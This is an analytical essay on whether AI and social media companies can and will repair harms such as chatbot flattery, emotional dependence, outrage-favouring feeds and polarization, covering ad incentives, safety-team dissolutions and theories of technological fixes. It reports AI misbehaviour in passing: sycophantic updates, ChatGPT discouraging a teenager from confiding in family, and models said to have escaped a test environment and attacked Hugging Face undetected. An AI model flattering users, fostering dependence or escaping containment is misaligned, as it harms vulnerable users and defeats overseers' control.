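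OpenAI once studied how ChatGPT use relates to people's mental and social well-being, in work with MIT that began in the autumn of 2024. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and asked 981 other people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more, and the correlation doesn't show which. An A/B test that limited some people's use and tracked their social lives for several months would give better evidence.

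Users can also resist a repair that works. After GPT-5 arrived, some complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose among personalities, including a friendly one. A warm manner need not mean flattery. But a study that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite found that training models to be warmer could make them less accurate and more sycophantic, so a company that restores the warmth its users miss has to check that it has not also restored the flattery.

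## Commercial incentives and the authority of safety teams

A company can have a working repair and still have a commercial reason not to use it. In February 2026 the research scientist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI because it had begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), she compared the company's course to Facebook's and warned that it was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Her warning is one version of a general argument about why safety teams may fail even when their methods work:

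1. The company's revenue depends on how much people use its product.
2. Some features that harm users also make them use the product more.
3. Safety staff can advise against those features, but other people decide.
4. Harmful features therefore persist, unless they also cost the company money.

This can happen without anyone wishing users ill. Decision-makers only have to give more weight to an increase in use they can see this week than to a harm they may never see.

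### Why effort follows the measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, rewarding the measured results draws effort away from the other tasks, and a stronger reward can leave the employer worse off.

Suppose a product manager at a chatbot company divides 40 hours a week between attracting daily users and checking whether the product does its users any good. Each task yields the square root of the hours she spends on it, so every extra hour adds less than the one before. In the long run, the company benefits equally from both. With no bonus, she cares equally about both and gives each 20 hours. The company then starts to reward her for daily users, which it can count every morning. If a gain in daily users becomes r times as valuable to her as an equal gain in users' well-being, her best choice is:

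hours on growth ÷ hours on well-being = r²

| Value of growth to her (r) | Hours on growth | Hours on well-being | Growth result | Well-being result | Total benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bonus) | 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 36 | 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

Each increase in an employee's bonus improves the figure her boss watches but lowers the total, even though she cares about users as much as before. Because nobody measures users' well-being, the company's records show only success.

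Holmström and Milgrom suggested that employers in this position should weaken the bonus, sometimes to nothing, or give the unmeasured work to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the measured result. A company that sets up a separate safety team is taking the second approach. But a chatbot's manner affects both growth and well-being, and the company has to make a single decision about it. A separate team protects the hours that safety staff spend on checks, but doesn't give them any say over what the company does with their findings.

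OpenAI began tracking use more closely in early 2023, when Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, had an audience measurement company record how often people used it each hour, day, week and month. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because colleagues who cared about impressive research asked why use should matter. Two years later, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for judging updates. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher, said he left partly because the company focused on measures such as user growth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He complained that it neglected risky basic research, which is also hard to measure. Neither account describes how OpenAI pays its managers, but praise and promotion can motivate people in the same way as a bonus.

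### How the companies earn their money

How strongly revenue depends on use varies with who is paying.

| Source of income | Effect of heavier use |
|---|---|
| Advertising | Gives the company more chances to show ads |
| Flat monthly subscription | Costs the company computing power, but people who use a product often are more likely to renew |
| Business contracts | Can raise income where the company charges by use, but the employer paying the bill wants finished work, not long chats |

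Feeds make most of their money from advertising, so the argument applies fully to them. Chatbots have been moving towards advertising too. Until February 2026, someone who talked to the free version of ChatGPT for five hours a day cost OpenAI money, although she also added to the user numbers it could show investors. OpenAI then began placing ads in the Free tier and in Go, its cheapest paid tier, so her five hours can now bring in revenue. OpenAI says the ad income helps pay for wider access.

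OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. Its sales reached a rate of $1 billion a year in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers were using it by October, up from 20,000 in late August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cites the company's finance chief as saying that the rate was $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last. OpenAI's total revenue was already running above $40 billion a year in August, according to TNW, so even the $3 billion rate is at most 7.5% of the total. Advertising gives OpenAI a growing reason to want heavy use, but the company does not yet depend on it as Meta does.

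OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it will not optimise for time spent, which MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* calls a notable departure from most platforms that carry ads. The design supports the promise about answers. One system writes the reply, and a separate one reads the conversation, searches for matching ads and picks candidates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This separation keeps advertisers from buying favourable sentences in the answers, but OpenAI still has an interest in having more conversations in which to show ads.

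The developer Reece (2026), in *Ads are coming to ChatGPT*, doubts that such promises will hold, because a company that makes money from ads will find it hard not to optimise for more of them. OpenAI could also keep its promise about time to the letter while working to make people return every day, and its managers have set targets for the number of daily users.

Of the harms AI products cause, emotional dependence may be the one that ad revenue encourages least. OpenAI's *Ad policies* restrict ads in sensitive areas such as dating, and they list loneliness, grief and relationship distress as forms of personal vulnerability. If the company keeps ads out of conversations about these subjects, it earns nothing directly when a lonely user talks all night. But it would have to recognise such conversations, and the same user may see ads the next morning when she asks about holidays.

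In February 2026, Anthropic pledged that Claude would carry no sponsored links or product placements and that advertisers would have no influence on its answers, Slashdot reported. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even clearly separate ads would create an incentive to increase the time people spend and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company has introduced them. The argument is sound, though it was easier for Anthropic to act on because it earns its money from businesses and subscribers and had no advertising income to give up. Even without ads, Anthropic has a reason to want people to come back, since a subscriber who stops using Claude will probably cancel.

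### The Code Orange memo

Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the flattering GPT-4o update, both described earlier, support the premise that harmful features increase use. Test users of the GPT-4o update returned more often. In October 2025, OpenAI's managers faced a related problem when people liked a safer product less.

That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo of goals, one of which was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

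The message is good evidence that the head of the product saw a conflict between safety and use, but weaker evidence that OpenAI gave up safety in response. A team can win daily users with faster answers or better search, and in the same month the company released the update that clinicians judged to handle distress better. But OpenAI also brought back a friendlier personality that month, and the 5% goal had a deadline.

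OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People often do return because they find it useful, but a count of returning users, like other measures of engagement, also includes people who have become dependent.

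Some evidence also suggests that commercial pressure towards more flattery is weak. Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that users rated an extra-flattering chatbot less useful, also asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, with an incentive to answer honestly. Extra flattery slightly reduced demand. People also did not ask for AI advice most often on the tasks where it moved them least from their first inclination. The researchers conclude that companies could make more sycophantic models but currently choose not to.

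That is a serious objection to any claim that competition must make chatbots steadily worse, but competition may still keep them from getting much better. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a flattering chatbot to an unflattering one, so a company might lose customers by removing most of the flattery, even though adding more would gain it none. Short experiments also provide little evidence about the small group of people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

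Fixing a feed may also reduce use only slightly. The five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced total time spent by only about 2%. Whether a company accepts even a small loss depends on who has the authority to decide.

### Teams that companies broke up

Social media companies had dissolved several of the teams best placed to study their products' effects before chatbots became popular. After the 2020 US election, Facebook broke up its Civic Integrity team, which had worked on election misinformation, and moved its members into a larger integrity group. Frances Haugen, who had been on the team, said this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest enough in safety. Facebook denied disbanding the team and said it had merged it so that others could use its methods. In 2022 Meta also closed its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in new products.

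Days after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company laid off nearly all of its machine learning ethics team, whose members had helped publish the finding that Twitter's ranking favoured right-leaning content. When Gauthier and colleagues studied the ranking the next year, they had to do so from outside the company.

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly.

| Team at OpenAI | Its work | What happened |
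|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Keeping control of future AI that is smarter than people | Dissolved in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing for AI as capable as people | Dissolved in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company to its stated mission | Dissolved in February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Split up in July 2026, by one account; OpenAI denies disbanding it |

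OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that a safety team can have a mandate but lack the resources to carry it out. According to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Miles Brundage, who advised the company on AGI readiness, left later that year because he thought he could be more effective outside. His colleague Rosie Campbell then cited his departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team among her reasons for leaving, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

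Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), which reported the end of Mission Alignment, proposes judging AI companies by how long their safety teams survive. This is a poor measure for everyday harms, because none of the four teams worked mainly on flattery, misinformation or emotional dependence. Other changes at OpenAI are more relevant to these harms. In 2025 it moved the Model Behavior team, which had objected to the GPT-4o update, into its post-training group. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the work on making ChatGPT safer for vulnerable users, left in July 2026 as the company folded safety into its research division. Its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left soon afterwards, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*.

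Safety staff also face pressure from sources other than advertising. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and had studied sycophancy, resigned in February 2026, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic had pledged days earlier to keep ads out of Claude. His team had also been free to do research that was uncomfortable for the company. In January, it reported that thousands of Claude conversations a day left users with a distorted view of reality.

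### Inside the product team or outside it

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about wording. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, but the accounts disagree on whether a team still connects them.

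TNW sets out a case for putting safety staff inside the teams that build products. Colleagues can end up filing warnings with a central team without anyone acting on them, and its members may know less about a model than the engineers who trained it. Many security departments have spread their specialists across other teams for these reasons. The drawback is that no single team has a full overview, and outsiders can't tell whose job it was to object.

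The case for safety staff working inside the product team is stronger for flattery and dependence than for bioweapons. An outside reviewer who first sees a chatbot shortly before launch can only ask for a delay, and by then the engineers have months of work to defend. Someone who helps choose the reward signals can prevent flattery before training starts. The weights in a feed's ranking also need constant adjustment, and a reviewer who sees only big launches would miss most of those decisions.

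But this arrangement puts the safety specialist in the same position as Holmström and Milgrom's product manager. If her boss judges the whole team by daily users, she will be under pressure to judge her own work that way too. A company can reduce that pressure by letting someone outside the product team, such as a head of safety, decide her pay and promotion. It would also have to judge the product team by some measure of how users are doing, or her colleagues would have little reason to listen to her.

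### The power to stop a launch

Teams that guard against catastrophic misuse generally have more power over a release than people who work on everyday harms.

| | Catastrophic misuse | Everyday product harms |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Flattery, dependence, one-sided answers |
| When testers can find the problem | Often before release | Often only after weeks of real use |
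| Power over a launch at OpenAI | Failing some tests can hold up a release | Since 2025, a promise that bad behaviour can do so too |
| An example | OpenAI slowed its next model in August 2026 because of its hacking ability | OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts |
| What ordinary users notice | Very little | A change in how the chatbot talks to them |

The August decision counts against the simplest version of the incentive argument, that AI companies always put revenue first. OpenAI found that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what it calls a critical threshold, and it accepted a delay in a fiercely competitive market. By early October it had also cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced ones, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports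 quits* (2026). OpenAI hasn't revealed who made the August decision, so outsiders can't tell whether safety staff had the authority to impose it or persuaded executives who did.

These powers have not always worked. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, and the breakout went unnoticed for months. Still, safety staff can cite a definite threshold for hacking ability. They have no agreed limit for everyday harms such as emotional dependence, so a team that says a chatbot "feels off" has to make its case against data on daily users. A written limit on flattery, set before the new model's A/B test results are known, would put that team in a much stronger position.

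### Learning from failures after release

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had just resigned after three and a half years at the company, attacked this approach in an *Atlantic* article titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the company's rules on catastrophic risk and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

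The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports the resignation of Robinson, who argued that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He also argued that AI needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation, which use several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. He thinks new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture.

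An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The pauses that year support this. But the reply is about how capable the models become, and Robinson also complained about how people work between pauses.

He mainly fears autonomous AI agents that behave like criminal gangs, for instance by locking hospitals out of their computers. A failure of that kind might be too large to learn from. The case for iterative deployment is stronger for everyday harms. Dependence develops slowly, so no test before launch will find all of it. A company can also withdraw an update that makes its model flatter users within days, as OpenAI did.

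Users suffer the failures from which the company learns, and some are permanently harmed. Some of the harm could also have been expected. In 2020 OpenAI's staff were already debating whether to let Replika, an app for making AI companions, use OpenAI's models, after users had become attached to their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

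OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, but dropping one outside customer is far easier than changing the company's own best-selling product. A company could give a new model to a small group, follow them for months and only then release it to everyone, as a middle option between trial and error on a billion people and waiting for certainty. This would delay every update, and competitors could release theirs in the meantime.

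### When harm costs money

The one exception to the incentive argument is that companies do remove harmful features that cost them money. How reassuring this is depends on how often harm costs the company money.

Damage to a company's reputation can quickly give it a commercial reason to fix a harm, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update. Trust can also win customers, which is presumably one reason Anthropic promotes its product as ad-free. But harms damage a company's reputation only when people notice and dislike them. A user whose chatbot has wrongly convinced him that he has made a great discovery may recommend it to his friends.

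Business customers are gaining influence over AI companies. OpenAI told shareholders in August 2026 that enterprise revenue had overtaken ChatGPT revenue. These customers have reason to demand accuracy, because a law firm that files a brief citing an invented case, for example, can lose money and clients. Their growing influence strengthens Kotran's argument that the public will benefit from the accuracy professionals demand. This is probably the best commercial reason to expect fewer false answers.

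Demand from business customers gives less protection against flattery and dependence. Few employers care whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier outside work, and a company can give its consumer product a different personality and memory from the version it sells to businesses. Demand for technical skill can even lead a company to keep a sycophantic model, as OpenAI did with the GG version of GPT-4o.

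Companies may face legal liability in the gravest cases. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. His parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI made its admission about long conversations and introduced its alerts for parents after the lawsuit. By November the company faced five lawsuits over deaths. Heidecke's team had been working on protections for vulnerable users before the Raines sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain all of the changes, but it gave executives a financial reason to support that work.

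A lawsuit needs an identifiable person with a serious loss and evidence that the product contributed to it. Chat records may provide that evidence after a death. They are much less useful to someone who has slowly drifted away from her friends. A feed that slightly shifts the opinions of millions of people leaves nobody with a loss large enough to take to court.

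## When a technical change can solve a social problem

A company with every reason to repair its products could still fail, because engineering cannot solve every problem. People have argued since the 1960s about which problems it can solve. According to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. The term means a technical change that solves a social problem without first changing people or institutions.

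### Weinberg's case for the fix

Weinberg (1966) argues in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that technical problems are simpler to solve than social ones because far fewer people have to make a decision. A social problem exists because many people behave in ways that harm society, and solving it directly means persuading them to give up a benefit now for a shared one later. Weinberg wrote that organising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy.

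Weinberg considered the intrauterine device (IUD) for birth control the most important new fix. A woman has to accept an IUD only once, while the pill works only if she stays motivated to take it every day. He also praised the campaigner Ralph Nader's observation that making cars safer would reduce deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully. A safer car protects even a drunk driver who ignores safety campaigns.

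Weinberg's longest example was the water shortage in places such as Southern California. Governments could take water from somebody else or persuade people to use less, but he preferred to remove the salt from seawater with cheap nuclear power. He asked what right experts had to deny people green lawns and swimming pools if there was an alternative. His case was partly moral, since a technical fix lets people go on living as they like.

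The practical half of this argument applies well to AI products. Nobody could teach a billion people to discount a chatbot's flattery, but a few engineers can make the chatbot less flattering for all of them. The moral half applies less well, because desalination gives people more of what they want, while a calmer feed or a less flattering chatbot takes away something many of them choose. Some users complained when GPT-5 was colder than the model it replaced.

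Weinberg conceded that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and unstable, and to replace one social problem with another. He credited the hydrogen bomb with preventing a large war, for instance, but called the resulting peace terribly fragile. He thought technology would never replace social engineering, his term for changing behaviour through law, education and organisation, but that it could make problems easier to solve and "buy time". By that standard, a repaired feed would succeed if it kept political hostility from growing while people dealt with its causes.

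### Solving the wrong problem

One of the ideas Weinberg called "really fanciful" was to give free air conditioning to every Black family in Watts, a district of Los Angeles where riots broke out in 1965, on the theory that hot weather made riots more likely. Even if it did, cooler homes would have done nothing about the residents' grievances.

The writer Evgeny Morozov criticised similar thinking in the software industry in his book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He called it solutionism, the habit of treating complicated social situations as neatly defined problems that the right algorithm can solve. He argues that solutionists choose an answer before they have properly examined the question, and that even a fix that works can destroy something valuable. For example, a feed designed to keep people calm might suppress angry political arguments that a democracy needs to have.

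*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explains in more detail how engineers mistake a social problem for a technical one. It describes five traps they fall into when they try to make software fair. Its main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The last column of the table applies the traps to feeds and chatbots.

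| Trap | Mistake | Example in a feed or chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Judging the software without the people who use it | Testing a chatbot's replies but not what users do after reading them |
| Portability | Assuming that a tool will work equally well in a new setting | Using a single scale of viewpoints to select notes in a country divided by religion and caste as well as politics |
| Formalism | Replacing a disputed idea with a formula | Treating a low outrage score as proof of a healthy debate |
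| Ripple effect | Overlooking how people will respond to the tool | Rewarding comments, as Facebook did in 2018, without expecting publishers to write more divisive posts |
| Solutionism | Never considering that the best remedy may not be technical | Responding to loneliness only by improving the chatbot |

A hypothetical example illustrates the framing trap. Suppose the court software recommends releasing 60% of defendants in each of two groups, and judges detain everyone else. If the judges reject 10% of the recommendations for one group and 30% for the other, they release 54% of the first group and 42% of the second. The court then treats the groups unequally, even though the software treats them equally, as its makers promised.

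Selbst and colleagues also warn that engineers can redefine a problem until the tool they already have solves it. A company might set out to reduce users' emotional dependence, find that it can measure only whether its chatbot's replies follow its own rules, and declare success when more of them do, even if users are as dependent as before.

These criticisms don't show that technical work is useless. Selbst and colleagues want designers to treat people and institutions as part of the system they build. For a chatbot company, this would mean testing how the chatbot affects users over several months. But almost any project could fall into one of their five traps, so the list does little to help a company choose which repairs to attempt.

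### Three rules for choosing a fix

In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules for predicting when research will lead to rapid progress on a social problem. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

1. The technology itself must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
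2. People must be able to judge its effects by clear and largely uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research must improve a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccination, which meets all three conditions, with teaching children to read, which meets none of them.

| | Vaccination | Teaching children to read |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | A vaccine deals with almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system | No technology does the same job, and results depend on how people put knowledge into practice |
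| Clear criteria | People can see that it prevents the disease | Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that methods had improved, even over a century |
| Technical core | Researchers have been improving vaccines for more than two hundred years | No method has become dominant for long |

Even a good method of teaching reading depends on thousands of teachers, who need training and time to use it well. This is true of phonics, which teaches children to match letters with sounds and which its supporters would cite as a reason for more optimism about reading. By contrast, a nurse can give a vaccine in seconds, and it works whether or not she understands immunology.

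Clear benefits also help people cooperate. In *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), Sarewitz points out that American parents, doctors, drug companies and politicians have supported vaccinating schoolchildren, though they agree on little else. The benefit of masks is less clear because it depends on the material, the place, how people wear them and how close together they stand. He calls vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar", and few social problems are likely to have as good a remedy.

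The rules are rough guides based on a few contrasting cases. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) describe them as a broad heuristic with advantages and disadvantages. A problem that doesn't meet them may still deserve research. Sarewitz says such research should be presented as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure, which fairly describes the experiments on prosocial ranking.

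### Applying the rules to four problems

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules give different answers for four of the problems that people hope AI companies will fix.

| Problem | Does the technology contain the cause and effect? | Can people agree on whether it worked? | Is there a technical core to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that flatters | Yes | Usually, if the user's claim can be checked | Yes |
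| A feed that favours outrage | Yes for what appears, but only slightly for how readers feel | No | Partly |
| A false post | Partly | Yes for plain facts, no for slanted ones | Partly |
| A divided electorate | No | No | No |

Training produces most of a chatbot's flattery, and different training can remove much of it without users having to learn anything or exercise willpower. Developers can adjust the reward signals used in training and compare each new model with the last on standard tests. Success is easy to judge when a user gets a date wrong and the chatbot corrects her. It is harder to judge when she says that her sister is selfish, because nobody has a reliable answer to check the reply against.

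A company may be able to fix its chatbot's flattery but make little progress on emotional dependence. A man who talks to a chatbot every night because he has no friends nearby needs something that training a model can't provide. There is also no agreed point at which comfort becomes dependence, and no proven treatment for engineers to refine.

If a feed favours outrage, the company could quickly move angry posts down, because it fully controls the order of posts. But the social problem is what those posts do to readers, and re-ranking experiments have found only small effects on political hostility. People also disagree about what would count as success, because some outrage is deserved.

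The ranking software and the A/B tests are mature. The software that identifies hostile posts is newer, and writers can learn to get around it. That alone does not rule out a fix, since flu viruses also change and manufacturers update the vaccine every year. But the manufacturers agree on what they are trying to prevent, whereas a ranking team may have to argue about its aim at every update.

A company could avoid some of that argument by letting each reader choose which posts to see less of. Success would then be much easier to judge, but the company would be solving a different problem from filter bubbles. The Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed mostly wanted to see fewer posts from the other political side, and were content to keep seeing posts that attacked it.

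Suppose a post falsely says that ambulances will have to pay the city's new charge for driving into the centre. If the company removes the post, nobody else will see it on that platform. A Community Note, by contrast, depends on volunteers and on readers who see it in time and believe it. Engineers can improve the formula that selects notes, but doing so won't produce more volunteers.

A technical repair works best on a plain factual error that somebody catches early. Anyone can check the council's rules to see whether ambulances have to pay the charge, but no document can confirm whether the charge will "kill the city centre". A post can also mislead readers using only true statements.

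Distrust also limits the repair, because a note that links to the council's website won't persuade a reader who thinks the council lies. The company could cite a different source, but it can't make the council more trustworthy. Similarly, Sarewitz observes that safety rules such as keeping six feet apart are expert judgements, which the public will widely accept only if it trusts experts and institutions.

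Researchers can measure how coldly voters feel towards the other party, but people don't agree that warmer is always better. Feelings might warm because politicians started to behave better, or because voters stopped caring about something that ought to make them angry. The solution to political division doesn't lie within any product, and nobody has a proven method that engineers could improve.

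Technical changes are less likely to solve a problem the more it depends on what people believe, feel and do, rather than on what the software produces. Companies have the most control over the software's output and can measure it most easily, so they are tempted to define every problem as one of output. Selbst and colleagues warn against this mistake.

### Causes outside the products

Political division also has causes other than feeds and chatbots. In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) combined eight measures of polarization among American adults into an index. Between 1996 and 2016, the index and all but one of the separate measures rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, even though the older group was much less likely to use the internet and social media.

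Suppose that internet use rose from zero to 80% among the young and to 30% among the old, and that going online made a person 10 points more polarized. If nothing else changed, average polarization would rise by 8 points among the young and 3 among the old. In fact, polarization rose more among the old. For the internet to be the main cause, either something else must have affected older people much more strongly, or the internet must have affected people who didn't use it.

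Gentzkow acknowledges in *Is Social Media to Blame?* that social media might polarize the young while something else polarizes the old. Young people might also pass their hostility on to older relatives, or social media might change what older people see on television. The three economists argue in a research brief for the Cato Institute that such effects would have to be quite large to make the internet the primary cause. Their data end in 2016, so they don't cover the feeds that people use now.

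Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro used 149 surveys from twelve countries to estimate how affective polarization changed over about forty years. In the United States, it grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020, on a 100-point scale. The table gives the average change per decade.

| Country | Points per decade | Country | Points per decade |
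|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | Japan | −0.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | Australia | −0.5 |
| France | +2.6 | Britain | −1.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | Norway | −1.5 |
| Canada | +1.5 | Sweden | −3.0 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | Germany | −3.7 |

The internet spread in all twelve countries, but polarization fell in six. Countries where more people began to get news online did not show clearly larger increases in polarization. It rose most where party leaders had moved furthest apart. An earlier version of the study, covering nine countries, concluded that the results best fit causes more distinctive to the United States, such as changes in who belongs to each party, growing racial divisions and partisan cable news.

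The published version is rightly more cautious. Twelve countries are too few to separate causes that often change together, and politicians may become more extreme because their voters already have. Some of the smaller trends could be due to chance. Using a differently worded survey question changed the estimated American trend by 1.2 points per decade. From 2000 onwards, the period more relevant to social media, polarization was rising in every country except Britain and Germany, which looks less reassuring than the forty-year average.

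A fall in polarization also doesn't prove that the internet is harmless. The internet may have pushed polarization up in Germany while stronger forces pushed it down. Studies designed to isolate the effect of digital media have more often found some harm. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that, in established democracies, both internet use and social media use increased political polarization. In one experiment it covers, however, polarization fell when people saw news on Facebook that challenged their views.

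Online products may have only a small effect on polarization. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* found that people's affective polarization was 0.03 standard deviations higher when they had been using Twitter, though that is a correlation. These studies suggest that online products are one cause of polarization, but probably not the main one.

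### Why a partial cause can be worth removing

Companies may still have reason to change their products even when someone else causes a problem. Causes can work together, so their shares of the problem need not add up to 100%. Suppose a politician's insults raise hostility by 10 points when a feed spreads them widely and by 4 points when it doesn't. The politician is responsible for all 10 points, because there would be no increase without him, but the company could still prevent 6 of them by changing its ranking.

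A remedy also doesn't have to reverse the original cause. Car makers don't make people drink, but safer cars prevent some of the injuries that drunk drivers cause. Similarly, a feed that shows less hostility might calm people even if feeds had nothing to do with the long rise in polarization. Boxell and colleagues' findings are therefore much stronger evidence about what caused polarization to rise than about what could reduce it.

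Whether a partial repair is worth making depends on its drawbacks and what else it changes. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds, for example, also left people less informed about current events. Users might also look elsewhere for the outrage that a feed stopped showing them. The largest risk may be that legislators, schools and parties conclude that the companies have dealt with the problem. Weinberg's fixes were supposed to allow time for other reforms, which does little good if nobody attempts them.

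### Is the chatbot format itself the problem?

Some researchers think companies are changing too little about the technology. In their view, making a chatbot less flattering isn't enough, because much of the harm comes from presenting AI as someone to talk to.

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that the chatbot format hides choices from users. A search engine returns a list of sources to compare, whereas a chatbot usually gives one confident answer and leaves out the alternatives. The user can ask for them, but she has to know that something is missing. Conversation also encourages people to treat the software as a companion. Someone who first asks for homework help may gradually begin to confide in the chatbot, because both happen in the same window and it always replies.

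*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the previous paper, goes further. It calls the single voice the "enabling condition" for three harms: people think less for themselves, hear a narrower range of political views, and lose sight of other cultures' values. The paper proposes showing several characters at once, such as a sceptic, an optimist, a fact-checker and a philosopher. Users would see them disagree and have to reach their own conclusions.

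The evidence only partly supports this objection. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found very different rates of inappropriate agreement among models that all answer in one voice, so a single voice doesn't force a chatbot to flatter. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which is hard to explain if the format always narrows people's views.

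Some of the studies that Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues cite also show that a single voice can encourage people to think. In one study of 94 university students, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that asked probing questions instead of supplying answers. Students who used it scored higher on their research projects and on a measure of reflective thinking. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues acknowledge that such chatbots still have only one voice. The useful change was in what the chatbot said, which post-training or a system prompt can control.

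Several voices could also make matters worse. In an experiment by Song and colleagues (2025), which the same review cites, a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated participants. If one model plays all the characters, they may also all leave out the same points, so the sceptic and the optimist could debate the city's driving charge at length without mentioning something the model always omits.

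The objection is stronger for emotional dependence. People become attached to something that remembers them, speaks in the first person and is available at any hour. Training a chatbot to be more honest leaves most of those features in place. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues suggest putting more AI into tools that do a defined job, with sliders, editable documents or linked sources instead of an imaginary partner. They accept that better chatbots would help, and that conversation suits some people, including language learners and users with certain disabilities.

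A company could test the objection by giving one group a model as a chatbot and another group the same model as a set of such tools, then following both for several months. If the tool users became less dependent without losing much of the help they wanted, better post-training alone would not be enough. The company would also have to change what it sells, which an alignment team rarely has the authority to decide.

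## Verification and pressure from outside the company

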